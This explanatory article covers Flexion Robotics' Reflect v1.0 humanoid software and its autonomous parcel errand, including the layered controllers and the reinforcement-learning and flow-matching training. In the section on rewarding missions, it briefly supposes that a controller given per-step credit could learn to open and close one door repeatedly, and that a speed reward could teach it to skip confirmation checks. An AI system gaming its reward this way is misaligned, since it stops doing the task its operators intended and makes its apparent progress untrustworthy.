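# Flexion Robotics' humanoid package errand: how the robot fetches a parcel, climbs stairs and unpacks a box without human steering

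## The errand, the company and the ideas needed to follow it

Reflect is software for humanoid robots, machines built roughly like a person, with two legs, two arms and a hand or gripper on each arm. Flexion Robotics, a start-up in Zurich, writes the software and runs it on other companies' robots. In a video Flexion published on 29 June 2026, a robot running version 1.0 fetched a parcel from a lower floor of an office building, unpacked it and put the contents in a drawer. The robot had one instruction, in ordinary language, and Flexion says nobody steered it.

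This errand is easy for an office worker but hard for a humanoid, harder than many things that look more impressive. Speakers at a conference in San Francisco said that a robot that can do a backflip may still struggle to climb a staircase or pick up a glass of water, as reported in Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). This is partly because engineers plan most jumps and dances in advance, as the American robot maker Figure AI notes in The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. The robot plays the movement back, and if an object shifts or a contact happens differently than planned, the movement fails. Engineers can plan much less in advance when the robot has to climb a staircase in a working office and fetch a parcel from somewhere beyond it.

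### The errand

Nikita Rudin, Flexion's co-founder and chief executive, quoted the instruction in a guest column for the Forward Future newsletter. The robot was told that a parcel of snacks had arrived for Flexion and that it should "Retrieve it using the stairs and come up using the elevator", then unpack it and put the items into the empty drawer on a shelf in the snack area. The robot went through the building, opened doors, took the stairs, picked up the parcel, called the elevator, rode back, unpacked the box and filled the drawer. Rudin says the whole run took four minutes.

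The instruction gives the robot a rough route and a final destination, but leaves it to work out from its cameras which doors are in the way, which elevator button to press, how to open the box and which drawer is empty. Neither Rudin's column nor the trade press coverage mentions a map of the building, so it is unclear whether the robot had one beforehand. Knowing the floor plan would make the errand much easier.

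The stairs are part of the outward trip in the instruction, and "come up" implies that the parcel was on a lower floor. The robot therefore most likely walked down the stairs empty-handed and took the elevator back up with the box, which is an easier test than climbing stairs with a load. A wheeled robot could presumably have used the elevator in both directions. The person who wrote the instruction chose to include the stairs, which is reasonable in a demonstration of a legged robot.

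Almost everything known about the run comes from Flexion. eWeek's *Flexion Reflect v1.0 Shows Why Humanoid Robot Software Matters* (2026) dates the video and attributes the claim of autonomy to the company. Rudin adds that the robot followed no scripted sequence and that nobody corrected it off camera. A video cannot confirm either claim or show how many attempts failed before the successful one.

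In a conference conversation the week before the release, available on Dailymotion, Rudin told the audience that robot videos hide the effort behind them. Until last year, he said, a hidden person was often steering the robot. Now that person is gone, but hundreds of people may have steered robots through that one task beforehand to produce training data. He advised the audience to look for long tasks that cover a lot of ground, and to be wary of films cut into segments of a few seconds. He asked them to treat Flexion's own video with the same caution.

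The errand's nearest precedent is probably Figure AI's kitchen demonstration, in which a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. Figure called that the longest and most complex autonomous task a humanoid had performed, though The Decoder pointed out that the company did not give error rates or the number of attempts. Flexion's robot took about as long but travelled farther, crossing a building and changing floors, while Figure's worked in one kitchen.

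The robot was a modified humanoid from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, according to eWeek. The article doesn't specify the model or the modifications, so readers can't tell how much of the robot's performance on the errand comes from the software and how much from any hardware changes, such as new hands or extra cameras.

Flexion claims much more for Reflect than one video can show. Chip.pl's *Rewolucja w autonomii robotów humanoidalnych. AI osiąga 90% skuteczności w złożonych misjach* (2026) lists handling parcels from 100 grams to 3.5 kilograms, using tools, crossing uneven ground, and dealing with stairs and moving obstacles while carrying something. A user can also change the instruction while the robot is under way. These claims may all be true, but the errand demonstrated only some of them. The company also concedes that Reflect works within a limited range of tasks, that some objects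 remain hard to grasp, and that the software can misread what is in front of the cameras.

### The company

Flexion was founded in December 2024, according to *Start-up Flexion baut ein Gehirn für alle humanoiden Roboter* (2026), a profile in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz. The profile lists Rudin as chief executive, David Hoeller as chief technology officer, Julian Nubert as head of perception and Fabian Tischhauser as head of hardware. All four founders were around 30 in August 2026, when the company had 43 employees. The profile also lists Marco Hutter among the founders, as an adviser. The company's name refers to the bending of a joint.

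The four come from robotics and machine learning at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal university of technology, and the chip maker Nvidia, according to *Ovaj startup gradi 'mozak' za humanoidne robote* from the Croatian outlet 24sata. 24sata dates the founding to January, while Bilanz and The Robot Report's *Flexion to use Series A to build sim-to-real, AI systems powering humanoids* (2025) give 2024. Rudin did a doctorate at ETH's Robotic Systems Lab while working at Nvidia, and was on the team that developed Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab, two robot simulators that much of the industry now uses.

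Rudin says he used one method on robots with every combination of legs, wheels and arms. He built a virtual world, let the robot learn there, then copied what it had learned onto the physical machine and hoped it still worked. He calls the last part "a very big if" and says it is why the work took a whole doctorate. Flexion applies the same method to humanoids and leaves the hardware to others. Its software covers every step from the sentence a user types to the commands that reach the motors.

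### How a robot comes by its skills

Rudin's remark about the person behind the curtain refers to teleoperation, in which a human steers the robot from a distance. The operator of a humanoid typically wears a motion-capture suit or a virtual-reality headset, and the robot's arms copy the operator's arm movements.

Teleoperation has two uses. An operator can steer the robot live, so that it only appears to act alone, or operators can steer it through a task many times to record examples from which a neural network learns to do the task without them. Flexion's statement that nobody teleoperated the robot applies to the errand itself and does not rule out teleoperation in training. In the interview behind TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, Rudin discussed how developers combine teleoperation data with other methods.

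Rudin nevertheless criticises relying on teleoperation. He gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a bottle of water from a table. After 50 to 100 recorded demonstrations it will more or less manage, but it fails if the bottle is moved, the lights are dimmed or people walk past in the background. *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (Rudin, 2026) also criticises the quality of the demonstrations. Operators judge depth badly and cannot feel what the robot touches, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same. Rudin sells the alternative, but his complaint about touch is easy to believe for anyone who has tried to pick something up in a virtual-reality game.

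Whichever way the robot learns, the result is a policy, a function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. A thermostat has a very simple policy. It reads the temperature and switches the heating on if the room is colder than the setting. A walking robot's policy is usually a neural network. It reads the angles of the joints and the tilt of the body and outputs a command for each motor, repeating this every fraction of a second while the robot is on its feet. The network learns how to turn readings into commands during training, without anyone writing down the rule.

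Reinforcement learning is one way to train a policy. The robot tries something and receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. Children learn to ride a bicycle in a similar way, but a robot needs far more falls, so developers prefer to let it fall in a simulator. Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one policy to control thousands of virtual copies of the company's robot at once. Each copy had slightly different physical properties, and the copies faced varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. The simulator produced years' worth of walking in a few hours, and the company says the policy then worked on the real robot without further adjustment.

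Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, teaches a model from correct examples rather than from its own mistakes. Developers train an existing model further on questions paired with the right answers until it produces similar answers itself, much as a new employee might learn to answer customers' letters by reading a folder of good replies. For a robot, an example might pair a picture of a half-empty box with the answer "take out the next item". But a model that has seen only correct runs has had no practice at recovering from mistakes, just as the employee would struggle with a letter unlike any in the folder. Reinforcement learning provides some of that practice, because the model has to continue from the results of its own choices. Flexion uses both methods, and reports that adding reinforcement learning raised completion of a 16-step internal test from 38 to 90 percent.

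Two kinds of model matter for Reflect. The first, a vision-language model, takes images and text and produces text. Someone who photographs the inside of a refrigerator and asks a chatbot what to cook is using one. In robotics, Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* predicts that such models will handle the more cognitive parts of a task, such as working out what to do, deciding where objects belong and tracking progress. Because the model produces only text, it cannot move a robot's arm by itself.

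A vision-language-action model closes that gap. It also takes images and an instruction, but it outputs movement. Given the same refrigerator and the request to take out the milk, it would produce a path for the robot's hand towards the carton. Flexion is far from the only company to use one. The Chinese company Xpeng runs its humanoid IRON on three frameworks, one of which is a vision-language-action model, according to Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China*.

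### Why the whole errand is harder than its parts

Robots had opened doors and climbed stairs before June 2026, as Rudin says. The difficulty lies in doing many such things in a row, partly because small failure rates compound. Suppose an errand has 16 steps and the robot has a 95 percent chance of completing each one, regardless of how the others went. Its chance of finishing the errand is 0.95 to the 16th power, or about 44 percent, so it would fail more often than not even though each skill would look nearly perfect in a short clip.

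If the robot notices when a step has failed and tries it once more, with the same 95 percent chance of success, both attempts will fail only once in 400 times. The chance of finishing all 16 steps then rises to about 96 percent, without any improvement in the robot's skills. This is why developers care so much about recovery. Chip.pl reports that after a failed grasp, Reflect can either repeat the action on the spot or replan the mission from what the onboard cameras show.

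The sum is too optimistic, however, because some failures do not allow a second try. The robot can reach again if its hand misses the box, but it probably can't continue the errand after falling on the stairs. It also has to notice a failure before it can try again, and a drawer that is almost shut looks a lot like one that is shut.

Each step also depends on how the previous one ended. If the robot picks up the parcel off-centre, it has to walk with an off-centre load and then reach around it to press the elevator button. Lifting something shifts a robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its arms can reach. Older systems dealt with this by separating walking from handling objects, so the robot walked, stopped, steadied itself, grasped and walked on, which works but is slow.

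The robot also has to keep track of its progress through the errand. A closed elevator door looks the same on the way to the parcel as on the way back, but the robot needs to act differently in each case, and it can't tell from a single camera image which trip it is on. The system therefore has to keep a record of what the robot has already done. An error in that record can ruin the errand even if every movement is perfect.

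A person standing by could correct all of this, but that would defeat the purpose. Rudin gives the example of a robot on a factory floor that needs redirecting every thirty seconds, which saves nobody any time because someone still has to stand there.

### The layers of Reflect v1.0

The jobs in an errand need to run at very different speeds. A robot can take a second to decide to look for the elevator, but if it takes that long to react to a stumble, it will probably fall. Developers therefore tend to split the software into layers, with slow, general models at the top and fast, narrow ones at the bottom. Figure AI reports that the lowest network in its Helix 02 system makes corrections 1,000 times a second and the one above it links the sensors to the joints 200 times a second. A third network handles language and planning.

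Reflect v1.0 has a similar structure. The top layer, the mission controller, is a vision-language model that Flexion has adapted. It receives the user's instruction and the camera images, keeps track of progress and chooses the next step, often by calling a skill, meaning a learned behaviour such as opening a door. It probably passes the motion layer a short task in words. The Robot Report described version 0 that way in November 2025, and eWeek's outline of version 1.0 is consistent with this, though it does not specify what is passed down. The motion layer combines a vision-language-action model with skills learned through reinforcement learning. In version 0, this layer used the task, images and a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings to produce a short stretch of collision-free target movement, such as a path for the hand to the box or for the whole body through a doorway. The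 whole-body controller receives those targets and moves all the joints to follow them while keeping the robot upright. Alongside these three layers, a runtime layer runs the models, carries messages between them, keeps logs, makes safety checks and isolates the processes from one another, normally so that a crash in one program does not bring down the rest.

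## How the robot decides what to do next

The mission controller works in a loop. It chooses a step, the layers below carry it out, and the controller then chooses the next step using the new camera images, the instruction and its record of the errand so far. eWeek writes that the controller selects tools, which here means anything it can call, including the robot's skills.

Flexion has not published the controller's prompts, its list of skills or how often the loop runs. But any controller of this kind has to determine on each pass whether the last step succeeded. It then picks the next step or, after a failure, chooses between trying again and changing the plan.

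### The elevator, one pass at a time

The table is a hypothetical example of the elevator part of the errand, because Flexion has released no logs of the real run. The actual controller may divide the job into larger or smaller steps.

| Camera image | Record so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator doors closed, call button dark | Took the stairs down, picked up the parcel | Press the call button |
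| Doors closed, button still dark | Pressed the button once | Press the button again |
| Doors closed, button lit | Pressed the button twice | Wait |
| Doors open, car full of people | Waited for the elevator | Let this car go and call another |
| Doors open, car empty | Called a second car | Walk in |

The second row shows a retry. The robot's finger missed the button, nothing else has changed, and the same skill will probably work next time. If a sign on the doors read "out of order", pressing the button again would not help, and the controller would have to replan. The obvious new plan is to carry the parcel up the stairs, but that contradicts the instruction to use the elevator. Flexion has published nothing that shows whether Reflect would take the stairs anyway or stop and ask.

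Chip.pl describes the retry after a failed grasp as local, which may mean that the motion layer repeats the movement without involving the controller. That would save time, but the controller would still need the result of the grasp to keep its record correct.

Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) points out that short tasks never require the skill of keeping such a record. Flexion hasn't disclosed whether Reflect's record is text, stored images or both. A written list takes little computation to process, but a false entry stays in it and misleads every later decision. Old images would let the model check again, but it would have to process much more material on each pass.

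The loop also makes it easy for a user to change the errand halfway. If the controller rereads the instruction on every pass, a new instruction takes effect on the next pass. Undoing finished work is harder because it requires an accurate record of what the robot has done. For example, if half the snacks are already in the drawer when the user decides they should go on the table, the record must correctly show which ones were put away.

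Passing steps down in words also has a drawback. "Pick up the parcel" doesn't specify where to hold it, so the motion layer has to work that out. If the controller detects that the bottom of the box is coming open, it can warn the motion layer only with a phrase that layer has learned to act on.

### From a borrowed model to a trained one

Developers were using language models to choose a robot's steps before ChatGPT existed. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes an early example, SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. When asked to clean up a spill, its language model could work out that the robot needed to get a rag and go to the spill, and that a placemat would make a poor rag. Separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movement, which proved to be the bigger obstacle.

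Version 0 of Reflect divided the work in the same way. Language and vision-language models broke the goal into subtasks and selected tools, and users could shape the result through prompting and fine-tuning, The Robot Report wrote in November 2025. An interview with Rudin that month used clearing a table as the example. GPT-class models can already distinguish trash from what should stay, so Flexion regarded common sense as solved, left it to those models and focused its training on physical manipulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Flexion Robotics raises $50M from DST Global and Nvidia* (2025).

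Rudin was still describing pre-trained models in the TWIML AI interview of 8 January 2026. Podsumo's *The Software Side of Robotics*, a summary of that episode, gives Gemini and GPT-5 as examples. Asked for a bottle of water from the fridge, such a model would list seven subtasks, starting with walking to the fridge and including closing its door afterwards.

Three weeks later, in an interview on 30 January, Rudin described the top layer slightly differently, as an open-source vision-language model that Flexion fine-tunes, according to Wordspike's *Forward Future Live* (2026). The difference may be because TWIML recorded its episode some time before releasing it, or because Flexion was using both kinds of model. The mention of fine-tuning in version 0 also suggests a gradual change. By June, eWeek called the mission controller a custom model.

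Flexion has not named the model it started from, but an open model would have made the next step easier. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can keep training it by any method, while customers of a closed model can use only the training methods its provider offers.

Within about seven months, the company went from regarding common sense as solved to training the layer that supplies it, probably because knowing the steps of an errand is much easier than completing them.

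### Zero, 38 and 90 percent

Rudin compares three kinds of controller on a 16-step internal evaluation. Off-the-shelf vision-language models never completed the mission, even with careful prompts and worked examples, and failed "almost immediately". A mission controller trained only with supervised fine-tuning completed it 38 percent of the time. Adding reinforcement learning raised that to 90 percent.

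Flexion has not disclosed which general models it tested or how many runs each controller got, so it is hard to judge how reliable the percentages are. It also hasn't listed the 16 steps, so it is unclear whether they match the parcel errand.

Flexion also hasn't disclosed whether the test took place in simulation or on a physical robot. In a simulation where every skill works whenever the controller calls it, the controller causes every failure. A physical robot would fail some missions by dropping boxes or missing buttons even if its controller were perfect, so a score of 90 percent would be far more impressive there.

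Press accounts differ on what produced the gain. Chip.pl credits reinforcement learning in many layers of the system. Jacobs, in *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages*, reports that Rudin calls the method the software's "secret ingredient" and says Flexion uses it from planning down to motor control. That may well be true of Reflect as a whole, but Rudin's own column ties the comparison to the mission controller. This is more believable because Version 0 already had a whole-body controller trained with reinforcement learning. Without the method in any layer, the 38 percent system would have lacked the part that keeps the robot upright.

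The model may have scored zero because it called skills that did not exist, or misjudged from the robot's head camera whether a step was finished. A lack of common sense seems less likely, since a model that can list the steps for fetching water from a fridge should be able to start an errand. Rudin gives no examples of these failures, so this is a guess, but it would explain why copying examples helped so much. Fine-tuning can show a model which skills it has and what a finished step looks like on camera.

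Published research makes a large gap between general and trained controllers plausible, though it can't confirm Flexion's figures. In *Reflective Planning*, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model extra training for multi-stage manipulation and found that it clearly beat several commercial models. Their controller first proposes an action. A second model then generates an image of the likely result, which the controller uses to reassess the action. *Seeing Farther and Smarter* (2026), which builds on this line of work, notes that even the best vision-language models struggle with precise physical concepts and long plans. Flexion has not said whether Reflect also generates images of likely results.

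### Why copying good runs falls short

Supervised fine-tuning does not give the model practice at recovering from mistakes. This is a bigger problem on longer missions, because one mistake leads to situations that the training examples do not cover, and those lead to more mistakes.

Suppose the robot's hand closes beside the parcel and the parcel tips onto its side. In nearly every example, the robot walks to the elevator after the grasp, so the controller sends it there empty-handed. The examples also lack a robot waiting to go up without a parcel, so the controller's next choice is even less reliable.

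This problem grows quickly with the length of the mission. In a 16-step mission with a 5 percent chance of a first mistake at each step, the controller would get 0.8 steps wrong on average if each mistake spoiled only its own step, but about 5.4 if the first mistake left it lost for the rest of the mission. Doubling the mission to 32 steps doubles the first average to 1.6 but triples the second, to nearly 17. Real controllers fall in between, because they sometimes recover by luck.

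Developers can add examples of recovery, but they have to guess which mistakes the model will make. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, describes the same problem in lower-level vision-language-action models, which are fairly easy to get working some of the time but hard to make reliable. The company's method, Recap, lets the model practise and learn from its own attempts. Copying every attempt would teach the model to repeat its mistakes, so Recap separates good attempts from bad ones, partly through human corrections and partly through reinforcement learning.

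### Rewarding the finished mission

The simplest reward for a mission controller is 1 if the robot finishes the mission and 0 if it doesn't. After each batch of attempts, the basic rule is to make every choice in a better-than-usual run a little more likely and every choice in a worse-than-usual run a little less likely. In symbols, this is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) ]

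Here θ stands for the model's weights and J(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest. π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) is the probability that the model picks action aₜ at step t, given hₜ, which is all the information it has at that step (the instruction, the images and the record). Σₜ sums over the steps of a run. R is the run's reward, b is a baseline, usually the average reward, and E is an average over many runs.

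Suppose the controller finishes 40 percent of its missions, so b is 0.4. A successful run then counts for 0.6 and a failed one for −0.4. The formula pushes all the choices in a run in the same direction, so it takes many runs to distinguish the good choices from the bad ones.

Suppose that in half of the training runs, the controller checks that the drawer is open before the robot lets go of the first snack. Of these runs, 60 percent succeed, compared with 20 percent of the others. If the reward R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline b is the average reward of 0.4, then R − b averages +0.2 for runs with the check and −0.2 for runs without it. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though nobody labelled it as the right answer. Recovery from mistakes can improve in the same way.

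The formula may also explain why Flexion would start with supervised fine-tuning. If a controller never finishes a mission, it scores 0 every time, so the baseline is also 0 and the formula produces no change. A controller that finishes 38 percent of its missions provides plenty of successes and failures to compare.

Partial credit for individual steps would let the training start from a weaker model, but a controller rewarded for each door it opens may learn to open and close the same door repeatedly. Flexion has published neither its reward nor its algorithm, so it's unclear how closely its method resembles this basic version.

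Training the controller takes a great many attempts. At four minutes each, 10,000 missions would take one physical robot four weeks without a break, so Flexion presumably did most of the training in simulation.

Rudin says the improvement came from making the whole sequence more reliable, without any one ability getting dramatically better. Small gains at each step could have this effect. With 16 equally hard and independent steps, overall success rises from 38 to 90 percent if success per step rises from about 94 to 99.3 percent, which would be hard to notice in a video of any single step.

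### What the controller still gets wrong

According to eWeek, Flexion admits that the mission controller can misread images, and Reflect's recovery behaviours do not cover every kind of failure. Some misreadings do little harm. If the controller mistakes a lit elevator button for an unlit one, the robot presses it again and loses a few seconds. But if it mistakes a shut drawer for an open one, the snacks land on the floor while the record lists them as put away, so nothing prompts the controller to go back for them.

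The controller can also make a mission fail by acting too early, even when it reads every image correctly. If it calls the walking skill as soon as the hand closes, before a new image confirms that the parcel is in the hand, the robot may leave without it. Waiting for confirmation adds a little time to every step, so a reward that favoured fast missions could teach the controller to skip the wait. A reward for completion alone would discourage skipping it, provided that doing so made enough training missions fail.

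Reinforcement learning does little to prepare a robot for failures that never occur in training. If simulated elevators always stop at the right floor, the controller isn't trained to detect a wrong stop, and a robot that gets out at the wrong floor will look for the snack area there.

### Videos of people

According to Jacobs, Flexion trains the top layer on videos of people doing everyday tasks to teach it what has to happen and in what order. The robot's separately learned skills handle the physical movements. A news aggregator's summary of *This Humanoid Robot Is a Terrifyingly Competent Office Intern* also mentions a "master AI" trained on human videos. These may not be independent reports, since Jacobs draws on a WIRED article that the aggregator also appears to be summarising. Rudin's column, which describes the controller's training most directly, does not mention videos.

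The claim is plausible for supervised fine-tuning, which needs images paired with the correct next step. Someone could create those pairs without a robot by cutting a film of a person unpacking groceries into steps and labeling each one.

But training on videos can't explain the jump from 38 to 90 percent. A recording doesn't respond to the controller's actions, so the controller can't use it to test them. People on film also seldom fumble a door handle, so videos, like any other set of good examples, give the model few mistakes to learn from.

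The phrase may also have a looser meaning. According to Wordspike, Rudin said in January that Flexion's higher layers learn from human data and only the control layer needs data from robots. "Human data" could include the ordinary pictures and text that developers first train any vision-language model on. Videos most likely supplied some of the fine-tuning examples, but Flexion has not disclosed how many.

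### Would a general model still score zero?

Other companies have chosen general models for this job. Figure AI has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and Elon Musk has described xAI's model Grok as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus robots, according to Epoch AI. That would look like a poor choice if Flexion's result of zero still held.

The general models have improved a great deal since Flexion ran its test. Rudin published the result of that test in July 2026. The same month, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested how well several language models could control robots at different levels, down to direct motor commands. Anthropic's Claude could write a program that walked a four-legged robot slowly through a maze, according to Understanding Robots. But when the models had to move a robot arm directly,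 the best of them succeeded 5.5 percent of the time on a well-known set of tasks, compared with 86 percent for a specialised model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and that month it put a block into a bowl in 95 percent of attempts at a test by the evaluator Robocurve, where Anthropic's Fable 5 had succeeded in 5 percent.

The test closest to Reflect's situation came out on 25 November. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine general models direct a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid by writing code, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model got five practice runs per task and could save notes for the scored attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models earned full marks for finding their way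 around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

That failure matters less than it seems for a mission controller, because the models in this test had to handle the laundry through code they wrote themselves, whereas Reflect's controller can call a skill that Flexion has already trained. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found a similar split in RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, where Astra did very well on tasks that needed reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones. Its author concludes that Astra is closer to a planner than to a model for fast, skilled movement, and Reflect's top layer needs a planner.

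AI models have also become better at checking finished work. Astra finds the mistake in a photo of badly assembled IKEA furniture about 80 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the best model of November 2025, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). Spotting a backwards bracket is probably harder than telling whether a drawer is open.

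Some in the industry consider planning largely solved. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues in the Hindustan Times that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, the intelligence to chain them into complex tasks will already be available. Rudin's 0 percent result is evidence against that view, but it comes from models that predate September and may be partly due to how Flexion connected them to the robot.

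The connection between the model and the robot's controls can make a large difference. Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms, first with the original controls and then with modified ones that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model.

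A current general model, given Reflect's skills and a few practice runs, would therefore probably no longer fail every 16-step mission. Whether it would reach 90 percent is much less certain, because the new benchmarks mostly consist of shorter tasks and no one has published results for the newer models on Flexion's test.

A trained controller would keep some practical advantages even over a general model that scored just as well. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. These pauses matter less for a planner than for a model that moves the arm, but a five-second pause before each of 16 steps would still add 80 seconds to a four-minute errand. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that robots would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection fails, and an elevator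 is a likely place for that to happen.

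## Handling parcels, doors and drawers

When the mission controller chooses a step such as "grasp the box", the motion layer turns it into a short path for the hands or the whole body. A long path would soon be wrong, because a box shifts when the robot touches it and people walk through offices. With a short path, the robot can move a little and then plan again from new images. Flexion described version 0's paths as collision-aware, according to The Robot Report, so the elbow should stay clear of the door frame while the hand reaches for the handle. But the layer can only avoid surfaces that the cameras have captured, and a parcel held against the chest blocks much of the view from the robot's head.

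### A general model and practised skills

Flexion hasn't explained how version 1.0 divides this work between its vision-language-action model (VLA) and the skills it trained through reinforcement learning. In the simplest arrangement, the controller would call a trained skill where one exists and use the VLA for the rest. TechSpot lists opening doors, climbing stairs and carrying objects among the actions that Flexion's robots practise in simulation, which is consistent with that arrangement.

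Another possibility is that the VLA brings the hand close to an object and a skill takes over for the contact. The two may also overlap completely, because developers can train a VLA itself by reinforcement learning. The robot maker Humanoid does this on physical two-armed robots, and its *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that the success rate rises with training time.

Even the boundary between the motion layer and the control layer below it is unclear. In November 2025, The Robot Report placed Flexion's library of skills in the control layer, but seven months later eWeek placed it in the motion layer. Flexion may have moved the skills up, or the two outlets may have divided the layers differently.

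Doors are a good candidate for a practised skill, because they look different but move in only a few ways. The handle of a hinged door moves in an arc. If the handle is 80 centimetres from the hinge and the robot tries to pull it 40 centimetres straight back, its hand would have to end up 89 centimetres from the hinge, 9 more than the door allows. The robot then strains against the hinge, loses its grip or pulls itself off balance. A policy trained on thousands of simulated doors can learn to let the hand follow the handle's arc.

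Appearance matters less for this skill, and Flexion tries to remove it. According to TBPN Digest, software such as Meta's Segment Anything, which outlines the objects in an image, simplifies the picture so that all doors look much the same to the robot. Snacks, however, come in many shapes, and the robot has to connect what it sees with the words of the instruction, which is the purpose of a vision-language-action model (VLA).

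### How a VLA produces a movement

Flexion has not published how its VLA works internally, but Ψ0 (psi-zero), an open model that runs on the Unitree G1 humanoid, is a useful example of one. Wei, Jing and colleagues (2026) built it from two networks. A vision-language model with 2 billion weights processes the instruction and the image from the head camera. A smaller network, the action expert, uses that output and the current positions of the arm and hand joints to produce the movement.

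Each action is a list of 36 numbers. Twenty-eight are target angles for the arm and hand joints. The other eight set the torso's lean, the body's height, and the speed and direction of walking. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, turns those eight into angles for the waist and legs.

The action expert produces a series of such actions at once, called an action chunk, and the length of a chunk varies between models. A version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 for a single robot arm produces 15 actions at a time and runs at 15 actions a second, so each chunk covers one second (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *TiPToP*).

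To make a chunk, the action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in steps until they form a sensible movement. Wei and colleagues trained it to do this with a method called flow matching. They took a correct action *a* from a recorded demonstration and mixed it with random noise ε:

a^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct action). The network receives the mixture a^τ and has to output the difference ε − a.

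Suppose the correct elbow angle is 40 degrees and the random number is 10. Halfway, at τ = 0.5, the mixture is 25, and the network should output 10 − 40 = −30. It never receives the 40 alone, so it has to predict the answer from the image, the instruction and the joint positions. The working robot has no recording to start from, so the software begins with a random number such as 10 and subtracts the network's output in small steps, which brings the angle up to 40. It does this for all the numbers in the chunk together, so that the fingers close when the arm arrives.

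The random start is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. If half of the demonstrations pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to average them may aim for the bottle. A network that starts from noise can settle on either side.

One pass through Ψ0 takes about 160 milliseconds, during which a robot carrying out 30 actions a second completes about five. To keep the robot from pausing or jerking between chunks of actions, Ψ0 computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, and Wei and colleagues trained it to continue from the actions already under way. This method made the robot's movement smoother but did not raise its success rate in a test that involved putting two toys in a box and lifting it. The robot finished 9 of 10 attempts with or without the method.

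### Picking up the parcel

The robot first has to find the parcel and work out its position. A VLA does this inside its networks, where an observer can't easily follow it. TiPToP, a system for robot arms, does the same work in separate steps. It uses a pair of stereo images to estimate the distance to every point. One network proposes ways to grasp whatever is in view. Meanwhile, a vision-language model identifies the objects and the goal, and another model traces the objects' outlines. The software then matches each proposed grasp to an object and searches for a collision-free sequence of movements. When a soda can stood in front of a packet of crackers, TiPToP planned to move the can first.

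Finding an object in an unfamiliar position is still hard for learned models. Ψ0 succeeded in only 2 of 10 long tasks when Wei and colleagues changed the objects' positions and orientations, and in 4 of 10 with new objects. Systems built from separate steps seem to have a similar weakness. *GeoMind* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding, tested both kinds of system on the same tasks, and both had low success rates. Flexion has not said whether earlier runs used the same box or put it in the same place.

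Next the robot has to choose where to touch the box. A light parcel may need only one handhold on a corner, but a heavy one would swing and twist out of the hand. Two hands on opposite sides are safer if both can reach and the cardboard doesn't buckle. Humanoids had handled boxes like this before Flexion's errand. In *WholeBodyVLA* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the robot squatted to lift one, turned and put it on a cart.

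Closing the hands raises the question of force, because the range of parcel weights in Chip.pl, 100 grams to 3.5 kilograms, is so wide. If the robot holds a box only by pressing on its sides, friction has to carry the whole weight. The force needed from each hand is

N = mg / 2μ

where m is the mass of the box, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip of the hands on the cardboard. With a plausible μ of 0.4, each hand has to press with about 43 newtons to hold the heaviest box but only about 1.2 newtons to hold the lightest. A robot that always pressed hard enough for the heaviest could crush a light, half-empty box. A hand underneath would reduce the pressure needed, and Flexion has not said which grip Reflect uses.

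The range gives limited information because it doesn't include sizes, shapes or success rates. The upper limit may also come from the robot's arms rather than Reflect. Wei and colleagues say the limited payload of their own robot, a Unitree G1, constrained what their model could do.

A robot can't see how heavy a closed box is, so it has to notice if its grip is too weak. Without touch sensors, it can look for the box moving relative to its hands, or for fingers that have closed further than they should. Cameras and a large model are slow for this. In the 160 milliseconds that Ψ0 needs for one pass, a dropped object falls about 12 centimetres. Touch can give earlier warning. *T-Rex*, by Niu, Liu and colleagues, describes a VLA that reacts to touch, built using 100 hours of touch-rich recordings and tested on 12 physical tasks. It is not known whether Flexion's modified Unitree has touch sensors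 in its hands.

If the grasp fails, the robot has to open its hand, find the box again and reach for its new position. Training on robot movements seems to help a great deal with this. In *OpenHLM*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on the same humanoid demonstrations. One already trained on other kinds of robot averaged 91 percent progress through four tasks and often corrected failed grasps. A model with the same architecture but no earlier robot training averaged 60 percent and rarely recovered. Flexion trained version 0's VLA mostly on synthetic data, so it is unclear how much of Reflect's ability to recover comes from its VLA and how much from reinforcement learning.

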